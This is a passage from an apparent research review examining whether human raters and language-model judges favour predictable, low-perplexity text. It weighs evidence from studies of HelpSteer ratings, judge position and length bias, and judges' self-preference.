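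I would put little weight on these extra checks. Only two of the four datasets clearly contain human preferences, because GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one and another mixed several sources. The checks also didn't control for correctness, so we would also expect a rate above 50% if raters chose the better answer and better answers were usually more predictable.

### Whether equal scores mean equal correctness

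HelpSteer's correctness scores come from people, who may mistake smooth prose for correct prose. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports evidence of a similar mistake. The researchers gave five models hidden instructions to answer cautiously, assertively, simply or in complex language. Crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a subset of 300. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

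| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers found errors in more than half as many cautious answers as the researchers did, but in less than a tenth as many assertive answers. They were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but many probably did not look much up. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers and typically made over £13 an hour, which suggests that they spent less than three minutes on a pair.

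The researchers' column is weaker evidence than the crowdworkers'. The researchers were testing their own hypothesis, and if the 300 answers were spread evenly over the styles, each percentage is based on about 60 answers. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% would then be two or three answers. The crowdworkers marked many more answers, so the fall in their error rate from 7.1% to 2.2% is more reliable.

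Assertiveness is also different from ease of reading. Comparing simple answers with complex ones tests ease more closely, and the crowdworkers' error rates hardly differed between the two. They rated the complex answers slightly higher for quality. If ease of reading had misled them, the simple answers should have had the advantage.

Later work supports the finding about confidence. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) found that voters on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, tended to prefer answers that made more confident statements and admitted less uncertainty. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people rely too much on overconfident models in other languages as well as English.

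Hosking and colleagues also found that a rater's general impression can affect correctness marks. They showed crowdworkers answers that a model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but their facts were no less true, yet the crowdworkers marked them as having more factual errors.

In the HelpSteer audit, this problem could make α too high or too low. If smooth prose raises correctness scores, then when two answers have the same score, the smoother one probably contains more errors. If raters' helpfulness scores depend on the same mistaken view of correctness, matching answers on correctness scores removes part of the bias, and α comes out too low.

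But correctness scores are also coarse. Two answers can have the same score while one is slightly more accurate, and if accurate answers tend to be more predictable, raters who notice the difference will favour the predictable answer for a good reason. That makes α too high. I can't tell from the published numbers which error is larger.

An auditor could settle this with better correctness scores, using arithmetic problems with known results, code that passes or fails its tests, and factual answers that experts have checked line by line against sources. If α stays near 0.6 when the pairs match on these measures, bad correctness scores don't explain it.

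### Whether predictable answers are better answers

One of two equally correct answers may be clearer, better organised or closer to what the user asked, and a base model may also assign it a higher probability. HelpSteer's raters were judging helpfulness, so they were right to reward clarity. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argues that the style and format of information are crucial to how people learn from it. On this view, part of α reflects a reasonable preference for good writing rather than a bias.

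Zhang and colleagues define α with true usefulness held fixed, but on HelpSteer they hold only rated correctness fixed. This seems to me the most serious objection to the HelpSteer result, because more accurate correctness scores would not answer it.

But text does not keep improving as it becomes more predictable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier findings that the quality of generated text falls when its likelihood is very high or very low, and that human writing is not the text a model finds most probable. The regression assumes that each reduction in surprise has the same effect on the odds. An auditor should also group the pairs by how predictable the answers are, or add a squared term. If raters stop rewarding predictability at the point where it stops improving the text, that would suggest they are responding to quality. If they keep rewarding it past that point, the case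 for a bias is stronger.

A more direct experiment would measure usefulness by task performance. Some participants would use the more predictable of two answers to do a task, such as fixing a bug or answering questions about a medical leaflet, and others would use the less predictable one. Separate raters would say which answer they preferred. If the preferred answers led to better performance, raters had good reason to choose them. If performance was the same but raters preferred the predictable text, α would be much closer to a true typicality bias.

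### Length, format and other differences

The HelpSteer data are observational. Nobody made an answer more predictable while keeping everything else about it the same, so anything that correlates with predictability could explain the raters' choices.

Length is an obvious candidate. Later tokens have more text before them and are often easier to predict, so long answers may have lower surprise scores on average. If raters also like long answers, a regression without a control for length credits some of that preference to predictability. To a rough approximation,

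α without the control = α with the control + λ × δ

where λ is the effect of length on the choice and δ is the average increase in length that goes with one unit of predictability. If λ × δ were 0.3, to take an invented figure, about half of the HelpSteer estimate would be a preference for length. If predictable answers tended to be shorter, δ would be negative and the missing control would have hidden some of the bias.

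Findeis and colleagues provide a useful list of traits to control for. They had a language model label which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, then scored how well those labels matched human choices, from −1 to 1. In 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, the highest scores were for structured formatting (0.17), length (0.16), factual correctness (0.11), examples (0.10) and confident statements (0.10). Voters favoured answers that the labelling model considered more accurate, but formatting and length matched their choices better.

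A short list of controls may be enough. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports that 5 to 10 plain-language concepts, such as using several paragraphs with headers, account for much of the preference signal in six datasets. Its successor, *What's In My Human Feedback?*, reports a similar result in seven datasets. I would also control for which model wrote each answer, because a stronger model may write answers that are both better and more predictable.

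But controlling for format can remove part of the effect of ease, because bullet points may appeal to raters by making an answer easier to read. There is little direct evidence on whether people prefer them. In a small check for *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs and favoured the version with markdown formatting in 57% of their verdicts, with a margin of error of 13 points. It is safest to report α both with and without the format controls.

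A randomised experiment would deal with all of these alternatives together. An editor would write two versions of each answer, one with more predictable wording than the other, keeping the claims and their order the same and the length and layout nearly the same. Someone else would confirm that both versions made the same claims, and raters would see them in random order. Hosking and colleagues came fairly close to this design, but their instructions changed the content as well as the tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

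The editor's predictable version might still be clearer, so the experiment would also need the usefulness test. Even so, an auditor would learn more about the cause from a few hundred rewritten answers than from another hundred thousand existing ratings.

### Raters with no real preference

Familiarity may have the most influence when raters have no strong opinion or don't want to spend time forming one. Survey researchers call this satisficing, or giving an answer that is good enough to complete the task. Hosking and colleagues make the same argument about AI ratings. Raters notice fluency at once, but checking facts takes work, so those looking for a shortcut will tend to judge the prose instead.

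*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) shows that people can give ratings with little thought. The researchers searched PRISM, a dataset of conversations with AI models, for people who had scored exactly the same exchange more than once. One rater gave the same chatbot reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, and judged that in 25 of them the rater had no real preference to report. They selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the 25 can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

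In another dataset, wording affected how harmful people rated various requests. Three pairs of requests asked for essentially the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's two scores were more than 30 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

This is evidence that surface features can affect ratings, but not that raters favour familiar ones. For two requests about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, yet the averages were almost the same, at 48 and 49, because individual raters were inconsistent in different directions. This inconsistency adds noise and pulls α towards zero. But the reactor requests averaged 80 and 65, so raters as a group did seem to find one wording more harmful.

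Tiredness is a plausible cause of satisficing, but Ghafouri and colleagues did not measure it. They report that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks, so removing the obviously careless ones would not solve the problem. Expertise may help a little. Findeis and colleagues found that experts and non-experts favoured the same traits, but experts favoured them less strongly (for length, about 0.31 versus 0.37). Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on simpler rules.

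A minority of raters could produce the whole HelpSteer effect. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of raters choose between equally correct answers without regard to predictability, and the other 20% always pick the more predictable one. The more predictable answer then wins 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 60% of the time, close to the 59% in HelpSteer for a difference of one standard deviation. The average α could be the same if all raters shared a slight preference for predictable answers.

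An auditor who knows which rater produced each label can test whether satisficing is the main cause of the preference for familiar text. The auditor can use the regression to estimate α separately for fast and slow judgements, for the beginning and end of a shift, and for raters who do and do not repeat their choices when shown the same pair again. If α is much higher for hurried or inconsistent raters, changing the rating task may help. If α is about the same for everyone, satisficing is probably not the main cause.

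## Testing whether a model judge rewards predictable text

The audit for human ratings also works for a model judge, with the judge's choices in place of the raters'. A judge is easier to test in one way, because an auditor who has its weights can calculate how predictable each answer is to that judge. But judges have other biases that can look like a preference for predictable text, and careless scoring can show such a preference where none exists.

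### Measuring the text and the judge

Nik Khah and Bahreini ran into a scoring problem while preparing *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, a September 2026 study of models that write and judge very short stories. One story was the single word "Silence", and its surprise score was 6.2 nats (natural-log units) per token, which means a typical token had a probability of about 1 in 500. Ordinary stories score about 2.

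The scoring model was given "Silence" without the writing prompt, so it had no context from which to predict the word. Without the prompt, short texts look less predictable simply because they are short. Suppose the first three tokens have a surprisal of 6 nats each and every later token has 2. A 10-token answer then averages 3.2 nats per token and a 200-token answer averages 2.06, although neither is more unusual than the other. This worsens the confounding of length with predictability that the human audit has to control for. Putting the prompt before the answer, as the writer saw it, and averaging over only the answer's tokens fixes this.

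A bare exam answer can also have a high perplexity just because the judge would have phrased it differently. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied judges that choose between exam answers in different languages. To account for differences in phrasing, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the style of the judge's own reply, and measured perplexity only on the words that carried the answer.

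Judges may also favour whichever answer comes first. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 verdicts from four families of open-weight models and found that swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. Random inconsistency can't explain a rate that high, because a judge that picks its favourite with probability p each time changes its verdict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. A judge that ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q changes its verdict with probability q² + (1 − q)². Gemma 2 changed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs, which fits a q of about 0.88.

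Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts cancels a judge's bias toward one position. It also produces a tie whenever the judge picks a different text after the order is swapped. If this happens often, a real preference for predictable text will look smaller than it is, so an auditor should report how often the judge's choice changes.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that position bias has almost disappeared from the language-model judges of 2026, but all five that it tested still favoured longer answers. However, *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of twelve judges, found an average lean towards the first answer, which was strongest in two small models from 2024. Its judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, while people chose it in 60.2% of the same comparisons. On overall quality, judges and people hardly differed when the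 two lengths were within 25% of each other, but when one answer was at least twice as long as the other, judges chose the longer one 9.1 percentage points more often than people did.

Nik Khah and Bahreini use a regression to control for length, much like the one for human raters. Their regression predicts the judge's probability of picking a story directly, so its slopes are changes in probability, whereas α in the human audit is a change in log-odds.

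These tests are only useful if the judge can do the task. To check this, Nik Khah and Bahreini paired intact stories with copies whose words were in random order, and passed a judge only if it chose the intact story at least 80% of the time. All seven models passed when asked which story was "better". When asked which was "more creative", the two base models passed but all five trained models failed, and one of those five chose the scrambled story 87% of the time. Scrambled text is extremely surprising to a language model, so an auditor who skipped this check might wrongly conclude that such a judge prefers originality. The check has to use the same wording as the audit, because changing one word changed which models passed. Passing doesn't prove general competence, since even when asked which story was "better", no judge reliably detected when a story answered a different prompt.

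### Judges compared with people

The best-known evidence that model judges reward predictable text comes from Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, each with two models' answers and a user's vote, and had eight models judge each pair of answers in both orders. For six of the judges, they could calculate the perplexity of each answer given its prompt. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity and calculated how often the judge and the human voters chose answer A in each group.

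The test includes human votes because predictable answers may be better, in which case people should also choose them more often. It is a sign of bias if an answer's win rate rises faster with predictability when the model judges than when people do. Four of the six judges showed this pattern: Koala, two sizes of Vicuna, and a Pythia model from the Open Assistant project. StableLM showed no clear tendency, and the paper's text and one of its captions give conflicting results for Dolly. In a follow-up, Llama 2 and Llama 3 judges also responded to perplexity more than people did.

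This comparison could underestimate or overestimate the judges' bias. The HelpSteer audit suggests that people also reward predictability. If so, the judges' true bias is larger than the gap. But Wataoka and colleagues did not control for length, and *PRIMEAPE* suggests that judges favor long answers more than people do, so part of the gap may reflect a preference for length.

Wataoka and colleagues also tested whether this preference for predictable text explains self-preference. They compared pairs that included the judge's own answer with pairs that did not. At the same difference in perplexity, every judge except Dolly and StableLM gave about the same win rates in both sets, so the researchers concluded that judges favour their own answers because the text is more familiar to them.

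That conclusion rests on few relevant cases. GPT-4 had by far the largest self-preference of the eight judges, but it was one of two for which Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities, so the explanation is untested on it. Four judges fit the explanation, but only two of them, the larger Vicuna and Koala, showed much self-preference. The smaller Vicuna showed little, and the Pythia model slightly underrated its own answers.

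Later studies find that familiarity explains some of the preference but not all of it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured how often nine open-weight judges wrongly passed work that an objective test or, for medical answers, a panel had failed. Within the quarter of texts that a judge found most predictable, judges still wrongly passed their own code 1.48 times as often as other models' code (95% interval 1.10 to 2.61). The ratio was 1.03 for medical answers and 0.94 for following instructions, where the interval includes 1. The 1.48 could still include some effect of familiarity, because a judge's own code may be the most predictable within that quarter.

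Awuni and colleagues measured predictability directly and controlled for length and estimated quality. Each one-standard-deviation increase in how predictable a judge found an answer, relative to its rival, multiplied the odds that the judge favored it by about 1.15. For HelpSteer's human raters, the factor was between 1.42 and 1.47. These figures are not fully comparable, because more than half of the judges' pairs became ties and the researchers scored only the first 400 characters of each answer. Adding predictability to the regression also reduced judges' estimated extra support for models from their own family by 61%. Awuni and colleagues warn against treating 61% as the share of that support caused by familiarity, because a third factor could make a text both predictable and attractive to a judge.

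In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, judge selections from a list of ready-made story ideas, with no model-written text to recognise. Self-preference disappeared once they controlled for quality and each judge's harshness, which is at least consistent with wording playing a role in self-preference.

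### GPT-4 and news summaries

When GPT-4's probabilities are unavailable, another model's can be used instead. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 rate 16 machine-written summaries of each of 100 news articles. Experts had already rated the same summaries. They then calculated the summaries' perplexity with an older GPT-3 model. The table gives the average perplexity of summaries rated 2 out of 5 and of those rated 5 out of 5.

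| Quality | GPT-4 gave 2 | GPT-4 gave 5 | Experts gave 2 | Experts gave 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 8.15 | 5.34 | 6.80 | 6.36 |
| Relevance | 7.53 | 5.51 | 7.14 | 6.26 |
| Factual consistency | 7.61 | 6.06 | 7.42 | 6.43 |
| Fluency | 7.45 | 6.01 | 7.71 | 6.39 |

Both GPT-4 and the experts gave higher marks to more predictable summaries. For coherence, the difference was more than six times as large for GPT-4 as for the experts. For factual consistency, the quality closest to truth, the difference was 1.55 for GPT-4 and 0.99 for the experts. For fluency, the differences were nearly equal.

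GPT-4 also tended to give higher scores to summaries of articles with lower perplexity. The articles had an average perplexity of 8.32 when GPT-4 gave the summary 2 for coherence, and 6.51 when it gave 5. The corresponding averages for the experts' scores were almost equal, at 7.67 and 7.63. If GPT-4's scores differed because harder articles produce worse summaries, the experts should have marked those summaries down too.

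The table probably exaggerates the difference between GPT-4 and the experts. It compares the perplexity of summaries grouped by rating, so the result depends on how generous each rater is. The experts gave mostly 4s and 5s for factual consistency, while GPT-4 often gave low marks. If one rater gives few 5s and another gives many, the first rater's 5s will be a more extreme group even if both respond to perplexity in the same way. A regression that predicts the rating from the perplexity would avoid this. Stureborg and colleagues also measured each summary's perplexity without the article, so a name that the article made predictable would still have counted as surprising.

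### When low perplexity reflects knowledge

An answer can be predictable to a model judge because the model has learned that it is correct. A model that has learned the capital of Australia will give "Canberra" a higher probability than "Sydney" when asked for it. If it then picks "Canberra" as a judge, its choice is both more predictable and correct. An audit based only on perplexity would count this choice as evidence of bias.

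In a study published in January 2026, Zhou and colleagues used exam questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages. Model judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and the other in another language. When the question was in English, most judges favored the English answer whether or not it was correct. Zhou and colleagues asked whether the judges simply preferred text with low perplexity, since models are trained on far more English than Yoruba.

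Perplexity explained only part of it. The correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. Zhou and colleagues then compared two regressions, one with perplexity alone and one that also included the language of the answer:

preference = β₀ + β₁ × (difference in log perplexity) + γ_language

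The γ terms were not zero, so the language bias is not only a perplexity bias. Adding them improved the predictions most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their perplexities are noisy, partly because nobody checked GPT-4.1's rewritten answers by hand. Noise in a predictor weakens its apparent effect, so some of the effect of perplexity can be wrongly attributed to the language terms. Perplexity per token is also unreliable for comparing languages, because models tend to split words in less common languages into more pieces, and the later pieces of a word are often easy to guess. Perplexity may therefore explain more of the language bias than these figures suggest.

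The judges' bias in favour of easy wording may be smaller than the correlation with perplexity suggests. Zhou and colleagues scored only the words that carried the answer, and low perplexity on those words often means that the judge believes the answer. Some of the correlation must therefore come from judges choosing answers they know to be right. The experiment proposed for human raters, which uses rewritten answers, would avoid this problem.

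### Whether training creates the preference

A judge could come to favour predictable text while learning to predict text, or later, when developers train it on examples and preferences. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested the second possibility with two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Both families start with a base model, which then goes through supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers) and direct preference optimisation, or DPO (training on pairs of answers ranked by preference). OLMo-2 also has a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

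Training made the models' stories more predictable. Each model wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts, and the other family's base model scored how surprising they were. Compared with stories from the base model of the same family, those from the trained OLMo-2 models were 7.0% to 9.2% less surprising per token, and those from Zephyr were 24% to 25% less surprising.

The judging changed much less. Each model judged 200 pairs of stories from the other family, 20 pairs per prompt. The table shows how the chance of picking a story as "better" changed, in percentage points, when its surprise score was 1 nat higher than its rival's. A negative number means the judge preferred predictable stories. The last column gives a one-sided 95% upper bound on how much more the trained judge favoured predictable stories than its base model did.

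| Judge | Change per nat | 95% interval | Upper bound on movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | −5.7 | −12 to −1 | |
| OLMo-2 fine-tuned | −4.8 | −11 to +1 | 1.1 |
| OLMo-2 DPO | −6.4 | −16 to +3 | 5.1 |
| OLMo-2 final | −6.9 | −18 to +3 | 6.4 |
| Zephyr base | +2.4 | −1 to +6 | |
| Zephyr fine-tuned | +2.3 | −2 to +8 | 1.9 |
| Zephyr DPO | +7.6 | −3 to +20 | 1.6 |

Most pairs differed by much less than 1 nat. The largest bound allows a shift towards the predictable story of 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. Both shifts are small, but OLMo-2's base model leaned towards predictable stories by only about 2.6 points on an average pair, so the data can't rule out that training doubled its preference. The stories also came from only ten prompts. Stories written for the same prompt resemble each other, so the 200 pairs carry far less information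 than 200 independent ones, and with only ten groups the intervals may be too narrow.

For comparison, an α of 0.57 in the HelpSteer regression corresponds to about 14 percentage points per nat when the choice is close to even. The effect was less than half as large for OLMo-2's judges and slightly reversed for Zephyr's. However, the interval for the final OLMo-2 judge includes 14 points, and short stories are a different task from general questions.

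Another weakness is that each pair compared stories from different stages of training, and the later stories were both more predictable and, quite possibly, better written. When Nik Khah and Bahreini controlled for stage, on stories of at least 400 characters, OLMo-2's slopes shrank to between −3.2 and +1.1 points. They therefore report only that they did not detect the growth they were looking for, and make no claim about whether these judges reward or penalize predictable text.

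A fairer test needs pairs of equally good stories from the same writer that differ in predictability, and Nik Khah and Bahreini could not produce enough of them. Asking the model for an improbable story did not make its stories less predictable. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose its words more randomly, made the stories less predictable but also made some of them incoherent. In one, a river appeared on a map and, in the next line, had not existed for centuries. The researchers also tried selecting the least predictable of the model's ordinary stories, but some of those made no sense. The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and they preferred the more predictable one in six. They never showed these pairs to a judge, because a judge that shared their preferences might have been correctly choosing the better stories.

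These results don't directly contradict Wataoka and colleagues, who compared finished judges with people, while Nik Khah and Bahreini compared judges with their own earlier versions. A preference that came from learning to predict text would show up only in the first comparison. OLMo-2's results slightly support the idea that the preference comes from this learning, since its base model is the only judge in the table whose interval excludes zero.

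### A causal account from search engines

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* suggests that models reward predictable text because they are trained to lower perplexity, so a text with high perplexity is likely to cover a subject that was rare in their training and that they do not fully understand. This is plausible, but it would mean that a low score reflects the judge's limited understanding of the subject more than a preference for predictable writing.

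In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) examine a related bias in retrievers, the models in a search engine that score how well a document matches a query. Retrievers built on language models tend to rank a machine-rewritten document above the human original, even when the content is the same. Wang and colleagues argue that the rewritten version's lower perplexity causes this.

The researchers first had Llama 2 rewrite documents at several temperatures. Higher temperatures gave higher perplexity, and the retriever's average score fell as average perplexity rose, with correlations stronger than −0.8 in all three collections of documents. Human annotators found that the versions differed little in quality. Correlations between averages look stronger than correlations between individual documents, so this result mostly shows the direction of the relationship between perplexity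 and score, not its strength.

Next, they estimated the effect with a two-stage regression. The first stage predicts a document's perplexity from whether a person or a model wrote it, and the second predicts the retriever's score from that predicted perplexity. With a single yes-or-no predictor in the first stage, the method comes down to one division:

effect = (mean score of rewritten − mean score of original) ÷ (mean perplexity of rewritten − mean perplexity of original)

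If rewriting cut perplexity from 30 to 20 and raised the score by 2, the estimated effect would be −0.2 per unit of perplexity. Wang and colleagues estimated this effect for six retrievers on three collections. Ten of the 18 estimates were negative and statistically significant, including five of the six for general web search but only one of the six for scientific papers.

The division attributes the whole effect of rewriting to perplexity. If Llama 2 also made the documents clearer, or repeated the subject of the query more often, the retriever might have scored them higher for that reason, and the formula would still count it as an effect of perplexity. The temperature experiment is less open to this problem because a machine wrote all the versions, though a higher temperature can also damage a text in ways that annotators miss.

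Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect the effect. A retriever of this kind begins as a model that fills in missing words, and developers then train it to give matching queries and documents similar vectors. Write L₁ for the loss on missing words, L₂ for the loss on matching, and d for the numbers that represent the document inside the model. Under certain conditions,

∂L₂/∂d = K ⊙ ∂L₁/∂d

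where every entry of K is positive and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The two losses then always slope the same way, so a small change to the document's representation that makes its words easier to predict also raises its relevance score.

The proof holds only under strict conditions. The averaged vectors of a query and a matching document must point in the same direction, the matrix that turns vectors back into words must have a special form, and training for search must preserve the model's mechanism for filling in missing words. The proof also replaces a standard nonlinear step with a linear one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't cover every real case.

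The theorem doesn't apply to model judges. A judge reads both answers together and then predicts a verdict such as "A". It has no separate vector for each answer to compare with a query, so it has no equivalent of the loss L₂. The looser idea behind the theorem might still apply, because a judge uses the same network to predict words and to reach verdicts, and features used for one task could affect the other. The retrieval results are weak evidence for this hypothesis.

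The temperature experiment would be easy to repeat with model judges, using rewrites of an existing answer instead of invented stories. A model is less likely to make mistakes when rewriting an answer than when inventing a story, so the less predictable versions might be more coherent than Nik Khah and Bahreini's.

### Which models the tests cover

Findings about judges go out of date quickly, so the table lists the models that each study tested for a link between predictability and scores or choices, with their release years.

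| Study | Models | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Wataoka and colleagues | Vicuna, Koala, Open Assistant Pythia, Dolly, StableLM, Llama 2 and 3 | 2023–2024 |
| Stureborg and colleagues | GPT-4, with perplexity from GPT-3 | 2023 |
| *Is the Judge Its Twin?* | Zephyr and OLMo-2, 7 billion parameters | 2023–2024 |
| Awuni and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2, Yi 1.5 | 2024 |
| Zhou and colleagues | M-Prometheus, Llama 3.3, Aya Expanse, Qwen 3 | 2024–2025 |
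| Pombal and colleagues | Gemma 3, Llama 4, Qwen 3, GPT-oss | 2025 |
| Wang and colleagues | BERT-type retrievers, not judges | 2018–2022 |

No published test of this kind appears to cover a judge released in 2026. Some of these studies used stronger closed models as judges but left them out of the perplexity analysis. Pombal and colleagues left out GPT-5 and two Claude models, and Zhou and colleagues' published breakdowns by perplexity and language do not include GPT-5.1. The obstacle is that an auditor needs the probability a model gives to every token of text it didn't write, which Wataoka and colleagues could not get from GPT-4.

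The history of other biases in model judges is a poor guide to whether a test would find a preference for predictable text. Position bias, the best-known fault of early judges, has nearly disappeared, but the preference for longer responses has persisted.

Auditors who use a closed judge can still score the text with an open model, as Stureborg and colleagues did. This measures how predictable the text is in general, which may differ from how familiar it is to the judge. The difference may be tolerable. When Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how much more familiar each story was to a trained model than to its base model, the results from two model families correlated at 0.68 for OLMo-2's stories and 0.80 for Zephyr's. An open model would therefore detect much of what training makes familiar, but could miss a judge's bias toward phrases peculiar to its own family.

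## Separating a judge's self-preference from deserved preference

If a model judge picks its own answer over a rival's 70% of the time, that doesn't show self-preference, because its answers may be better in 70% of the pairs. A judge that marks answers one at a time may pass 60% of its own wrong answers, but it may be just as lenient with everyone else's. A judge that can't answer a question itself may not recognise the right answer either, so it will accept some wrong answers, both its own and others'.

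An auditor has to allow for all three possibilities before calling the preference a bias. Most estimates of self-preference have shrunk as researchers have improved their controls since 2024, though a few judges still show a lot of it.

### Human votes as the measure of quality

Wataoka and colleagues adapted a measure called equal opportunity from research on the fairness of classifiers. They calculated how often a judge agrees with human voters when the voters preferred the judge's own answer, and subtracted how often it agrees when they preferred the rival's:

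bias = P(judge picks its own | voters preferred its own) − P(judge picks the rival's | voters preferred the rival's)

The result is 0 if the judge agrees with voters equally often whether they preferred its answer or the other one, and 1 if it always picks its own answer. In the Chatbot Arena data, voters preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the pairs it judged, and GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of them. Voters preferred the other answer in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 118 of them.

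1852/1960 − 118/278 = 0.945 − 0.424 ≈ 0.52

In one of the disputed pairs, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave a list, while GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the objects around the user. The voter preferred GPT-3.5's answer, and GPT-4 preferred its own.

A judge with no self-preference can also score about 0.5 if voters sometimes choose the worse answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge's own answers are better in 900 of 1,000 pairs, that voters pick the better answer 90% of the time, and that the judge always picks it. Voters prefer the judge's answer in 810 pairs where it is better and 10 where it is worse, and the judge agrees with them in 810 of these 820 pairs, or 99%. Voters prefer the rival's answer in 90 pairs where it is better and 90 where it is worse, so the judge agrees with them in half of these 180 pairs. The judge's score is the difference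 between the two rates, 0.49, although it made no errors.

The real data are lopsided in the same way, since voters preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs. Some of the 0.52 therefore probably comes from voters' mistakes. It would help to know whether another judge as capable as GPT-4 also disagreed with the voters about those 278 pairs.

### Whether judges recognise their own writing

A judge that favours its own answers without being told who wrote them may be recognising its own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested this in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, using news summaries by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people. They showed each model pairs of summaries and asked it which was better and, separately, which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy.

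They also hired 20 people to compare the models' summaries. The annotators preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's in 57% of comparisons and to Llama 2's in 63%. GPT-4 preferred its own summaries much more strongly than the annotators did, so the difference in quality did not seem to justify its preference.

Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using examples from 500 articles. Accuracy rose above 90%, and the models' preference for their own summaries increased roughly linearly with their ability to recognise them. Control copies trained on unrelated tasks, such as judging length or counting vowels, followed the same trend.

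This is suggestive, but training also made the models more confident in their choices between summaries. Both scores are averages of the model's confidence, so a general rise in confidence could push them up together. The copies trained on unrelated tasks fell on the same line, which also fits this explanation. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation alone does not prove that recognition causes the preference.

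Self-recognition may also depend on how it is tested. When GPT-4 was shown one summary at a time, it nearly always classified it as not its own, whether or not GPT-4 had written it. Later work by Davidson and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues found no consistent self-recognition across ten models.

### Gold judgments

Instead of relying on human votes, Zhi-Yuan Chen, Hao Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used other models to estimate how good each answer was. Three models unrelated to the ones being tested (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) voted on each pair, and the majority became the "gold" judgment. The measure of bias is then

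bias = judge's win rate for its own answers − gold win rate for the same answers

An apparent self-preference can disappear when a judge's choices are compared with those of gold judges. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answers over Llama 3.1 70B's 52.3% of the time, while Llama chose Qwen's 50.0% of the time, which suggests a slight self-preference by Qwen. The gold judges chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so by their standard Qwen slightly underrated its own answers.

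The gold judges agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 test pairs. That is enough agreement to estimate an average, but many judgments on individual pairs could be wrong. The gold judges are also three language models, which may share preferences that people don't have.

A bigger problem is that a judge can score high on this measure because it judges poorly, even if it doesn't favor its own answers. The tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B had a bias of 41.7 percentage points when its answers competed with Llama 3.1 70B's, while Qwen2.5-14B had a bias of only 2.1. If the tiny model's answers deserved to win 8% of the time and it chose at random, it would pick its own answers 50% of the time, for a bias of 42 points. A large bias in a weak judge may therefore have little to do with who wrote the answers.

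Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same "attractive" or "humorous" style. Llama 3.1 8B's bias fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 8.4 to 5.9, which suggests that these judges had been responding partly to wording. But the rewriting may also have made the two answers more equal in quality. If so, the gold win rate would have moved closer to 50%, and a judge that often guessed would have looked less biased for that reason alone.

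### Questions with checkable answers

Mathematics, multiple-choice questions and code that can be run against tests give a firmer standard of quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Wei-Lin Chen, Zhepei Wei and colleagues, 2025) used all three. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, and the researchers looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

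Much of the self-preference was deserved. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was the correct one 96.6% of the time. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figure was 95.2%. On code and general knowledge, both judges' figures were between 81% and 89%.

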